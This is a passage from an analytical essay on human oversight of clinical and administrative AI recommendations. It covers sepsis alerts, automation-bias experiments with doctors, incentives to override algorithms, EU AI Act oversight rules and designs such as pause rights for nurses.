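Each person who can stop a false alert can also stop a correct one. Suppose the system produces 100 high-risk alerts, of which 20 are correct, roughly the proportion at Duke. If the nurse passes on all of them, and the doctor treats 90% of the patients with sepsis and 20% of the others, the alerts lead to treatment for 18 patients who need it and 16 who do not. (The doctor's rates and those below are invented.)

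Now let the nurse screen the alerts, passing on 90% of the correct ones and half of the false ones. The number of septic patients treated is

20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 16.2,

and the number treated unnecessarily is

80 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 8.

| | Alerts passed to the doctor | Septic patients treated (of 20) | Others treated (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse passes on every alert | 100 | 18.0 | 16 |
| Nurse screens alerts first | 58 | 16.2 | 8 |
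| Nurse screens, and doctor accepts more of what she passes on | 58 | 17.6 | 10 |

Screening by a nurse halves unnecessary treatment and reduces the doctor's alerts by 42, but nearly two more patients with sepsis go without prompt treatment. The last row shows the result if a doctor who receives fewer false alarms takes the remaining alerts more seriously, treating 98% of the septic patients and 25% of the others. Most of the loss in prompt treatment then disappears. Screening could therefore help more by improving the doctor's attention than by removing false alerts.

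The calculation treats the nurse's and doctor's judgments as independent, but they aren't, because both read the same record and the same test result could mislead them both. The false alerts that get past the nurse are also likely to be harder to recognise. However, a doctor may still diagnose sepsis later without an alert.

### Does the nurse's response change what the doctor does?

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes another system, which sent alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. After its introduction, compliance with the sepsis protocol rose by 5.0 percentage points and the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported notifying a doctor or other provider in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner.

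The nurses' messages may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have been quicker to report patients who looked very ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that half of 100 patients look very ill. Nurses notify the doctor about 80% of these and 30% of the rest, or 55 patients in all. Doctors give prompt antibiotics to 90% of those who look very ill and 50% of the rest, and pay no attention to the nurses. The share treated promptly is then

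(40 × 0.90 + 15 × 0.50) / 55 ≈ 79%

when the nurse notified the doctor, and

(10 × 0.90 + 35 × 0.50) / 45 ≈ 59%

when she did not. The 20-point gap looks like proof that notification works, although in this example it has no effect at all.

For *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether doctors comply with the treatment process. To separate the nurse's influence from the patient's condition, researchers need something that changes how nurses respond but has no other connection to what doctors do. The number of other alerts a nurse receives that hour may not qualify, because doctors are often busy when nurses are.

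The same researchers had earlier designed an alert policy that takes staff behaviour into account. In *To Catch a Killer*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2021) tested it on past data from a large American hospital system. It detected 22% more cases of sepsis than the existing alerts. When both would have gone off, the new alert came 39 hours earlier on average. Past records cannot show how staff would have reacted to the earlier warnings. At Duke, nurses said that emergency doctors often saw no reason to treat a patient whose vital signs were stable, even though the system was meant to catch patients before they declined. A much earlier alert gives doctors more time to act, but they see less reason to because the patient looks less ill.

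The effect of Sepsis Watch is also uncertain. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed it had greatly reduced deaths, but describes their evidence as anecdotal. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) credits the system with better compliance, but its figures come from before the launch. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a summary of Elish and Watkins's report, Royer explains their suggestion that the nurses' calls may have improved care by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, whatever the quality of the algorithm's alerts. A hospital could test this by having the same nurses phone doctors about patients selected by a simple checklist.

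Randomised trials can avoid some of these problems. The SEPTIC trial, led from Columbia University, is testing electronic prompts about sepsis. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, describes a factorial design, which lets researchers test different kinds of prompt separately and together. If alerts go only to nurses for some patients, only to prescribers for others, and to both for the rest, the results could show whether involving nurses adds anything.

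### Psychological safety and overriding in Timișoara

In the Romanian survey described earlier, from a hospital in Timișoara, psychological safety was lowest among the nurses who resisted AI and highest among those who tended to over-trust it. One might have expected the opposite, with nurses in psychologically safe teams overriding more AI alerts, because studies of airline crews suggest that people speak up more when they feel safe with their colleagues.

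Part of this result follows from how Clej and colleagues formed the groups. They sorted nurses by six measures of strain and support: alert fatigue, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it), mental workload, poor sleep, resilience and psychological safety. A group formed partly on the basis of low psychological safety was bound to score low on it. The researchers added the labels about trust in AI later, after comparing the groups' answers to separate questions.

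An analysis of all the nurses together is better evidence. Nurses who felt less psychologically safe had a stronger intention to override alerts, even after the researchers adjusted for the other measures and for age, experience and type of ward. Clej and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people under strain may dismiss alerts defensively. Alert fatigue was also linked to overriding through moral distress, and this link was weaker among nurses who felt psychologically safe.

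Nurses on psychologically safe teams may still question alerts. The survey asked how likely nurses were to override, dismiss or modify a recommendation, but not whether they would discuss it with anyone. A nurse who trusts her colleagues may take a doubtful alert to a doctor, as Duke's nurses did, instead of dismissing it herself. She would score low on intention to override even if she questioned alerts every day. Psychological safety could therefore lead nurses to challenge more alerts but override fewer on their own, though it could also make them comfortable enough to stop checking.

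The survey did not record whether the alerts were right, so its results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In one scenario, a nurse who said they would dismiss a high-risk score for a patient who seemed stable might have been using sound judgment, or making the same mistake that Duke's nurses saw in doctors who waited for visible signs of illness. The "over-trusting" nurses, who were also the least tired of alerts, may have worked on wards where the alerts were better.

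Alert fatigue had the strongest link with intention to override, but the two measures overlap. The fatigue questionnaire included a statement about dismissing alerts without fully reading them, and the override measure covered dismissing AI recommendations, so nurses who dismiss alerts would tend to score high on both. The "resistant" label may also exaggerate the nurses' defiance, because those with the most alert fatigue averaged 18.9 for intention to override on a scale from 8 to 40, below the midpoint of 24.

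Each nurse answered only once, in early 2025, so the researchers could not tell whether a change in psychological safety came before a change in intention. The hospital was still introducing its AI tools, and fewer than one in five nurses had received formal training on any of them, so some may have been describing their views of AI in general.

### Simulated teams with an AI

Simulations let researchers watch people disagree instead of asking them about it. In the intensive-care study by Bienefeld and colleagues, the better-performing teams were more likely than chance to voice doubts about a colleague after consulting an AI-controlled ventilator. Three experienced specialists wrote the 29 to 34 items that measured performance in each scenario. These covered the accuracy and speed of the diagnosis and the choice of treatment, so the scores reflected the quality of a team's medicine rather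 than how freely it talked. But the researchers counted a doubt whenever someone contradicted what a colleague was saying or doing, whether or not the doubt was correct.

Those doctors and nurses were in the same room with a simulated patient, whereas a nurse at Duke had to phone a doctor she might never have met, about a patient only the doctor could see. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* argues that clinical training should treat AI as a member of the team, because its presence changes how the others communicate. A simulation of the Duke call could give nurses both correct and false alerts, only some of them with reasons for the score. Researchers could then count how often nurses persisted when the alert was right and how often they gave way when the doctor was right. They could also record how long each nurse waited before calling.

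## Whether senior and expert staff overrule more, and whether they are right

At Duke, an emergency doctor could reject a sepsis alert in a few seconds, and the nurse who had phoned about it usually gave way. The doctor's training is some reason to trust that decision, but seniority can affect it in other ways too. A senior doctor is usually better at spotting errors, which should lead her to reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones. She may also be more confident in her opinions, whether or not they are right, and have less to fear from disagreeing, which can lead her to reject more recommendations of both kinds.

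A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* worried that a junior doctor might not feel able to question an AI that confidently gave a wrong answer. A junior might also accept the answer because they didn't realize it was wrong. Experiments can help separate these explanations by giving doctors with different levels of experience advice that the researchers know is wrong, with no superior in the room.

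### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. On those two, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

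The researchers wrote all the advice but told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, yet the label made no measurable difference to their accuracy. A doctor who speaks dismissively of AI may therefore follow it as much as anyone else. Radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but experience did not predict who would follow the wrong advice.

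A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a clearer benefit from experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
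|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still misrated more than half of these mammograms. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases where the advice was right would therefore see little effect of experience.

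Some of those mistakes might have happened without any advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested this by comparing nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

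### Advice from language models

A language model's answer can include reasons and sources, which might help an expert find the flaw in a wrong answer or might make that answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Of these, 43 had finished their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with extracts from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

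In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the extracts supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Physicians seem to have judged the advice by its evidence, but an extract about the right disease can seem to support an answer without establishing it. The researchers did not control which wrong answers came with convincing extracts, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

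Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, but half of the physicians received suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Its published summary does not compare senior and junior doctors.

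The way a model presents its answer can greatly affect even experienced radiologists' diagnoses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. When GPT-4 gave a single, wrong diagnosis, 25% to 31% of the radiologists' answers matched it, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. When it listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a wrong diagnosis at the top, 63% to 80% of answers matched that diagnosis.

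A matching answer does not prove that the doctor deferred. A misleading scan or set of symptoms can lead the doctor and the software to the same error, so the radiologists might have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses unaided.

The largest comparison across levels of expertise appears to show that qualified doctors resist wrong advice well. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people on telling melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians on naming a wider range of skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice cut lay people's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points when it came with a language model's explanation and by 14.6 points when it came without one. Wrong advice with an explanation had almost no effect on the physicians. The study's lead author explains in Zewe's article for MIT News, *The benefits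 of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so even copying every wrong suggestion could not have lowered their accuracy by much more than that. The lay people, who chose between two answers, were right 69.7% of the time without AI.

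Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students were "deferential", by about seven percentage points after adjustment. They counted people as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Someone with an 11.5% chance of naming the disease unaided, who ignored the AI completely, would get two such cases wrong with a probability of

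0.885² ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

Most doctors who ignored the AI could therefore be counted in the deferential group. When the AI was wrong, physicians got the case right more often than students did, but that may reflect better diagnosis as much as greater independence.

### Who rejects advice, and how often they should

All these experiments test responses to wrong advice, so a senior doctor who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly while losing the benefit of the right ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) covers both right and wrong advice. Ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 diagnoses from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. The figures for junior residents in the last column come from subtracting the other groups' figures from the total.

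| | Initial disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Final answer right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as senior residents did, and were right at about the same rate when they rejected it. Junior residents rejected it slightly more often than senior residents and were right much less often when they did. This suggests that residents gained judgment during their training without becoming more willing to reject the AI's diagnosis. Professors seemed more willing to reject it than senior residents but not noticeably better at judging when to do so, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

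When clinicians accepted an AI diagnosis they had first disagreed with, they were right 96% of the time. Wrong advice did not cause most of the new mistakes, because in 33 of the 46 cases where a clinician changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis.

### Power and advice

Psychologists have studied why powerful people might reject advice more often, though mostly in studies with human advisers. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, hears someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. If she starts at 100, hears 140 and settles on 110, she has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 25%.

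*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, professionals rated their own power at work and their colleagues rated how well they took advice. In the last two, both experiments, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. More powerful people consistently used advice less, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the final experiment, their answers were also less accurate.

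Powerful people may fail to distinguish good advice from bad. In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), Tost, Gino and Larrick told participants whether their adviser was an expert or a novice. People with little or moderate power gave the expert's advice more weight, while those who felt powerful discounted expert and novice advice about equally. The difference came partly from confidence and partly from feeling competitive with the adviser, and it shrank when the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative.

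Ignoring good advice is more costly when the adviser is better than the person receiving it. Suppose that a doctor's estimates typically miss by 10 units and the software's by 5, and that their errors are independent. Giving the software a weight of 25% reduces the typical error to

√(0.75² × 10² + 0.25² × 5²) ≈ 7.6.

The ideal weight of 80% would reduce it to about 4.5. Habitual mild scepticism does little harm between colleagues of equal ability, but it can lose most of the benefit of a more accurate system.

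This research did not test professionals overriding AI. A consultant may not feel she is competing with software, or may feel it more strongly if she thinks the software could replace her. Still, the research suggests that a hospital should not assume its most senior staff override more because they see more errors. To find out, the hospital would have to count how often they reject correct recommendations.

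Doctors can also underuse good advice when there is no obvious difference in power. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 26 fully qualified physicians and 24 residents. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have distrusted the model's answers or asked it poor questions.

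### Overriding to look skilled

Fear of blame has so far been the main influence on whether people override an AI recommendation, and it usually discourages them. Concern for reputation can encourage them instead. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers override a good algorithm to convince their manager that they are worth employing.

In the model, a worker forecasts which of two outcomes will happen. Half of the workers are highly skilled and more accurate than the algorithm, and the rest are less accurate. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager does not. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome, and uses them to judge how likely the worker is to be skilled.

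The employer would do best if skilled workers relied on their own judgment and the others copied the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override it, so any override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the worker's forecast turned out wrong. Less skilled workers would therefore start overriding too. As more of them did, an override would become weaker evidence of skill. Overrides would stop increasing when a less skilled worker whose own judgment differed from the algorithm's gained as much, on average, from following it as from overriding it. Overriding would still make her look more capable, but it would also make her more likely to be wrong.

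The table shows Weitzner's numerical example and a second one with larger, invented differences in accuracy.

| | Weitzner's example | Larger differences |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled worker's own accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Algorithm's accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Skilled worker's own accuracy | 62% | 85% |
| Average accuracy if workers acted as the employer wants | 61% | 80% |
| Average accuracy when workers protect their reputations | 58.5% | 73.5% |
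| Share of disagreements in which less skilled workers override | 98.5% | 65% |

In both examples, the employer would get better forecasts from the algorithm alone than from workers who can consult it. In the second, a less skilled worker is right in only 29% of her disagreements with the algorithm, yet she overrides it in about two-thirds of them. She knows she is less skilled, but she overrides the algorithm because always agreeing with it would reveal this to her employer.

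If Weitzner is right, the workers with the most to prove, who are often junior, would override the AI to appear skilled. A resident whose contract is up for renewal might want to be seen disagreeing with the software, while an established consultant could accept its advice without anyone doubting her skill. But Weitzner's model includes no penalty for a wrong override except damage to the worker's reputation for skill. A nurse who could be disciplined or sued for a wrong override has a strong reason to comply, and which motive is stronger would vary between workplaces.

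The model also assumes that the manager always learns the outcome. Weitzner considers letting only the worker see the algorithm's forecast, which would remove the incentive to disagree just to impress. He doubts this is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its results. Hiding the forecast would also prevent an employer from checking which overrides were mistaken.

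Doctors think less of colleagues who rely on AI. In Yang, Dai and colleagues' *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 on average when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for making it. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern. The clinicians still thought AI was useful for making assessments more accurate.

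The experiment supports Weitzner's premise that relying on software can damage a professional's reputation. It did not test whether overriding the software improves that reputation, because the three descriptions did not include both a physician who accepted a recommendation and one who rejected it. It also did not vary the physician's rank, so it cannot show whether peers would judge a resident more harshly than a consultant. A doctor can reduce the damage by forming a view before consulting the AI, which also made mock jurors more lenient in the malpractice experiment described earlier.

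### Whether overrides improve decisions

Studies of real decisions test more directly whether people with authority override well. About 90% of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Weitzner argues that reputation could explain part of this result, but he accepts that some judges may have made mistakes.

Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on courts assigning similar cases to different judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 go on to miss a court date or commit an offence, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 10 do. The 20 extra releases then account for about eight more cases of misconduct, which suggests a misconduct rate of 40% among those 20, whom the strict judge would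 have jailed. The estimate depends on the two judges' defendants being similar and on both judges ranking defendants in roughly the same order.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern among hiring managers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the ratings hired people who left sooner. These managers had information from meeting the applicants that the test lacked, but on average it did not improve their choices.

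Both studies measure success by a single outcome, but the decision-makers may have had others in mind. A judge might release someone charged with a minor theft who is likely to miss a court date, and detain someone with a lower risk score who has threatened a former partner. A count of misconduct could then make the judge look worse than the algorithm even if the decisions prevented more serious harm. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call this "omitted-payoff bias" in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). A manager might also prefer an excellent employee who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three. Hoffman, Kahn and Li checked output for the workers whose records they had and found no sign that managers were making this trade.

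Another reply is that people sometimes have information the algorithm lacks, as seems true of the minority of bail judges who outperformed it. An average across all judges or managers would hide such people. But extra information is not enough, because every hiring manager had some. The person must also know which details predict the outcome, and a friendly conversation at an interview may not predict it.

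Medical expertise may help little when the doctor has no information beyond what the AI provides. In the experiments for *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians saw little more than an AI's classification of each patient and whether the patient recovered. They had no symptoms, history or scans to apply their training to, and they struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes what appears to be the same research and reports that the physicians were no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people had been in an earlier study.

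Overrides helped more in a study where the specialists were about as accurate as the software. In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, radiologists and residents chose how to carry out 800 CT scans with recommendations from a language model. The radiologists correctly overruled the model in 36 cases and wrongly chose a different protocol in 18, so about two-thirds of their overrides were right. Residents did at least as well, with 39 correct overrides and 16 wrong ones.

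The net benefit was smaller than it appears from those counts. With the model's help, radiologists chose the best protocol in 741 cases and residents in 750, compared with 738 for the model alone. The counts of wrong overrides probably leave out cases in which the doctor replaced the best protocol with a merely acceptable one. Overruling the model still did no harm on average, unlike in the bail and hiring studies.

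Chanda and colleagues' skin specialists did less well when they overruled the AI. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians did not adopt CORA's answer in 92 of these, and they were right in 31, or 34%. The ear specialists and trainees were right in 32% of the cases in which they rejected the AI. These doctors had ample medical training and no superior to fear, but about two-thirds of their overrides left them with a wrong answer.

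### What better AI does to an override

A low share of correct overrides does not necessarily mean that staff have poor judgment. The share also depends on how often the system errs. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that a reviewer doubts, and f the share of right ones that she doubts. If she overrides whenever she has a doubt, the share of her overrides that are right is

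pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that she doubts 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. If the system errs in 10% of cases, the share is

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

If a better version errs in only 2%, the share falls to 20%, even though the reviewer is just as skilled. The table covers 10,000 recommendations. Its last column shows how many times as harmful accepting a wrong recommendation must be as rejecting a right one for her overrides to do more good than harm.

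| System's error rate | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations rejected | Share of overrides that are right | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 120 | 490 | 20% | 4.1 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 8.3 |

If accepting a wrong recommendation and overruling a correct one do equal harm, this reviewer improves decisions only when the system errs in more than about 7.7% of cases. Below that rate, the employer would get better results by telling her to accept every recommendation. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those in most of these experiments, so overrides may be useful less often with newer models than the experiments suggest.

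More accurate AI also narrows the gap between experienced and inexperienced staff. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. At that rate, the very experienced readers would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced ones 62%. If only 2% of the suggestions were wrong and readers responded as they did in the experiment, the figures would be about 82% and 79%. The gap would shrink from nine or ten points to three because experts are better at resisting wrong suggestions and would see fewer of them.

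The rarer errors are, the more important it is that reviewers leave right recommendations alone. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers overrule 60% of the wrong ones (d) and 5% of the right ones (f), 20% of overrides are correct. Raising d to 90% would increase that share to 27%, while reducing f to 1% instead would increase it to 55%. A hospital could therefore gain more from asking staff to overrule only on specific evidence, such as a catheter or a known diagnosis of leukaemia, than from encouraging general suspicion.

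Both d and f may change when the system changes. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be subtle, which would lower d. Reviewers who rarely find mistakes may also check less carefully. Bad experiences can instead raise f. At 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model, a minority of poor responses led clinicians to ignore many useful ones, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Clinicians may take time to start paying attention again after a model improves.

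Rare errors can still justify frequent overriding if they are severe and an override does little harm. With a 2% error rate, the reviewer would reject about four right recommendations for each wrong one she stopped. That would not be worthwhile if each rejection delayed antibiotics for a patient with sepsis. But if one recommendation in fifty was for a fatal dose, and each rejection held back a drug for only ten minutes while a pharmacist checked the dose, the hospital should want her to object even though 80% of her rejections would be wrong.

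## Designing oversight for people without power

Laws on human oversight mostly describe an overseer who understands the system, notices its errors and can stop it. A nurse or a call screener may fit that description and still change nothing, because her manager counts her overrides or the doctor she phones doesn't listen.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop a high-risk system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to halt the system with a stop button or similar.

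The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, the 2028 date covers AI in medical devices, which would normally include a sepsis alert. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.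 A private hospital could therefore run an alert it installed in 2027 for years without meeting either article.

The Act does not define "authority" or "support". Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers lack causal power if their workplace ignores them. By that standard, nurses would not have authority in a hospital whose doctors ignored their objections. But the hospital could argue that a job description and a working override button are enough. Neither article mentions the time an overseer needs, protects her from punishment or requires a superior to answer her. The Act requires two people to verify some remote biometric identifications separately, but one could be the other's manager.

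Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness alone may not help much, since Skitka's best-trained student crews had learned about the bias and still followed many of the aid's wrong instructions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has published guidance on overseeing automated decisions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) advises that operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). An EDPS checklist (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. The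 law firm DLA Piper reports that the checklist also covers escalation procedures, performance indicators and analysis of why failures happened.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks requirements like these can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do the checking that the policies require. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility, which can leave frontline staff with the blame. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

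Green would move the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One reply is that people are sometimes better overseers than Green suggests. Allegheny County's hotline staff were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had distorted, even though they did not know about the fault. Another is that the AI Act does not rely on the overseer alone, since Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that the Act's demand for effective oversight is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns whether a human took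 part in the decision.

Green's remedy, a review before adoption, also has limits. Reviewers cannot know in advance that a particular patient will have a dialysis catheter. They also have to agree on a measure of success, which is easier when counting deaths from sepsis than when judging fairness in welfare decisions. An agency that has already chosen its software may not test it very hard.

These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they do less to answer his worry about blame. A hospital can still buy an unreliable alert, name a nurse as its overseer and blame her when a patient dies. Requiring evidence that she can stop a wrong recommendation would make that harder and give the hospital a reason to try some of the designs below. Most of them come from fields other than AI.

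| Design | Barrier it removes | Where it comes from | Tested with AI recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to pause | Waiting for approval | Factories | No |
| Trigger based on worry | Having to explain a hunch | Hospital rapid-response systems | No |
| Equal protection for overriding and complying | Fear of punishment | Employment law | No |
| Separate route for challenges | A superior who has already decided | Hospitals and airlines | No |
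| Duty to answer | Being ignored | Hospital rapid-response systems | Partly: Duke's doctors took calls about alerts, but not about objections to them |
| Two-challenge rule | Giving up after one attempt | Airline cockpits | No |
| Judgment before output | Automation bias | Independent double reading | Partly: mock jurors judged it |
| Institutional testing and monitoring | Reliance on one worker | Public administration and safety testing | Partly: researchers have measured overrides in courts and child welfare |

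### Pausing without deciding

Many approval rules treat stopping a recommendation and replacing it as a single power. A hospital could separate them by letting any nurse hold a recommended treatment for a few minutes, after which a doctor would decide whether it should go ahead. Toyota's assembly lines work similarly. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes to look, and the line stops if the problem isn't fixed in time.

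A pause also lowers the personal risk of objecting. The earlier decision rule included a worker who feared blame but also cared about her patient, and who would override only if she thought the recommendation at least 64% likely to be wrong. Suppose that a mistaken pause costs her 2 instead of 8, because a short delay is easy to forgive, and does the patient 1 unit of harm instead of 10. If the doctor then decides correctly, she should pause when the probability of an error is above

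(2 + 0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 25%.

The benefit of a pause depends on the delay doing little harm. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen could not have paused, but on Asiana 214, calling off the landing would have worked much like a pause, because the crew could have flown around and tried again.

A pause can fail if nobody responds, so the rule has to specify what happens when the time runs out. That should be different for a blood test than for a large volume of fluid. Pauses can also fail if managers count them against the people who use them.

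### Worry as a sufficient reason

Many hospitals already let nurses call for help on a hunch. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, nurses call a "trigger" when a patient newly meets one of several criteria, such as a heart rate below 40 or above 130, or a sudden change in consciousness. "Marked nursing concern" is also enough. Two leaders of the programme, the physician Michael Howell and the nurse Patricia Folcarelli, described it in a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

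Some doctors had feared that nurses would overuse the concern criterion. Folcarelli said they rarely used it, and that when they did, there was usually a real problem, even if nobody could yet identify it. Rare use may also mean that nurses were holding back. Some would phone to say they were "thinking of calling a trigger", and the doctor would talk them out of it. Others turned up a deteriorating patient's oxygen without calling anyone. The hospital responded by making the high-oxygen mask a trigger, so using one now meant calling a doctor.

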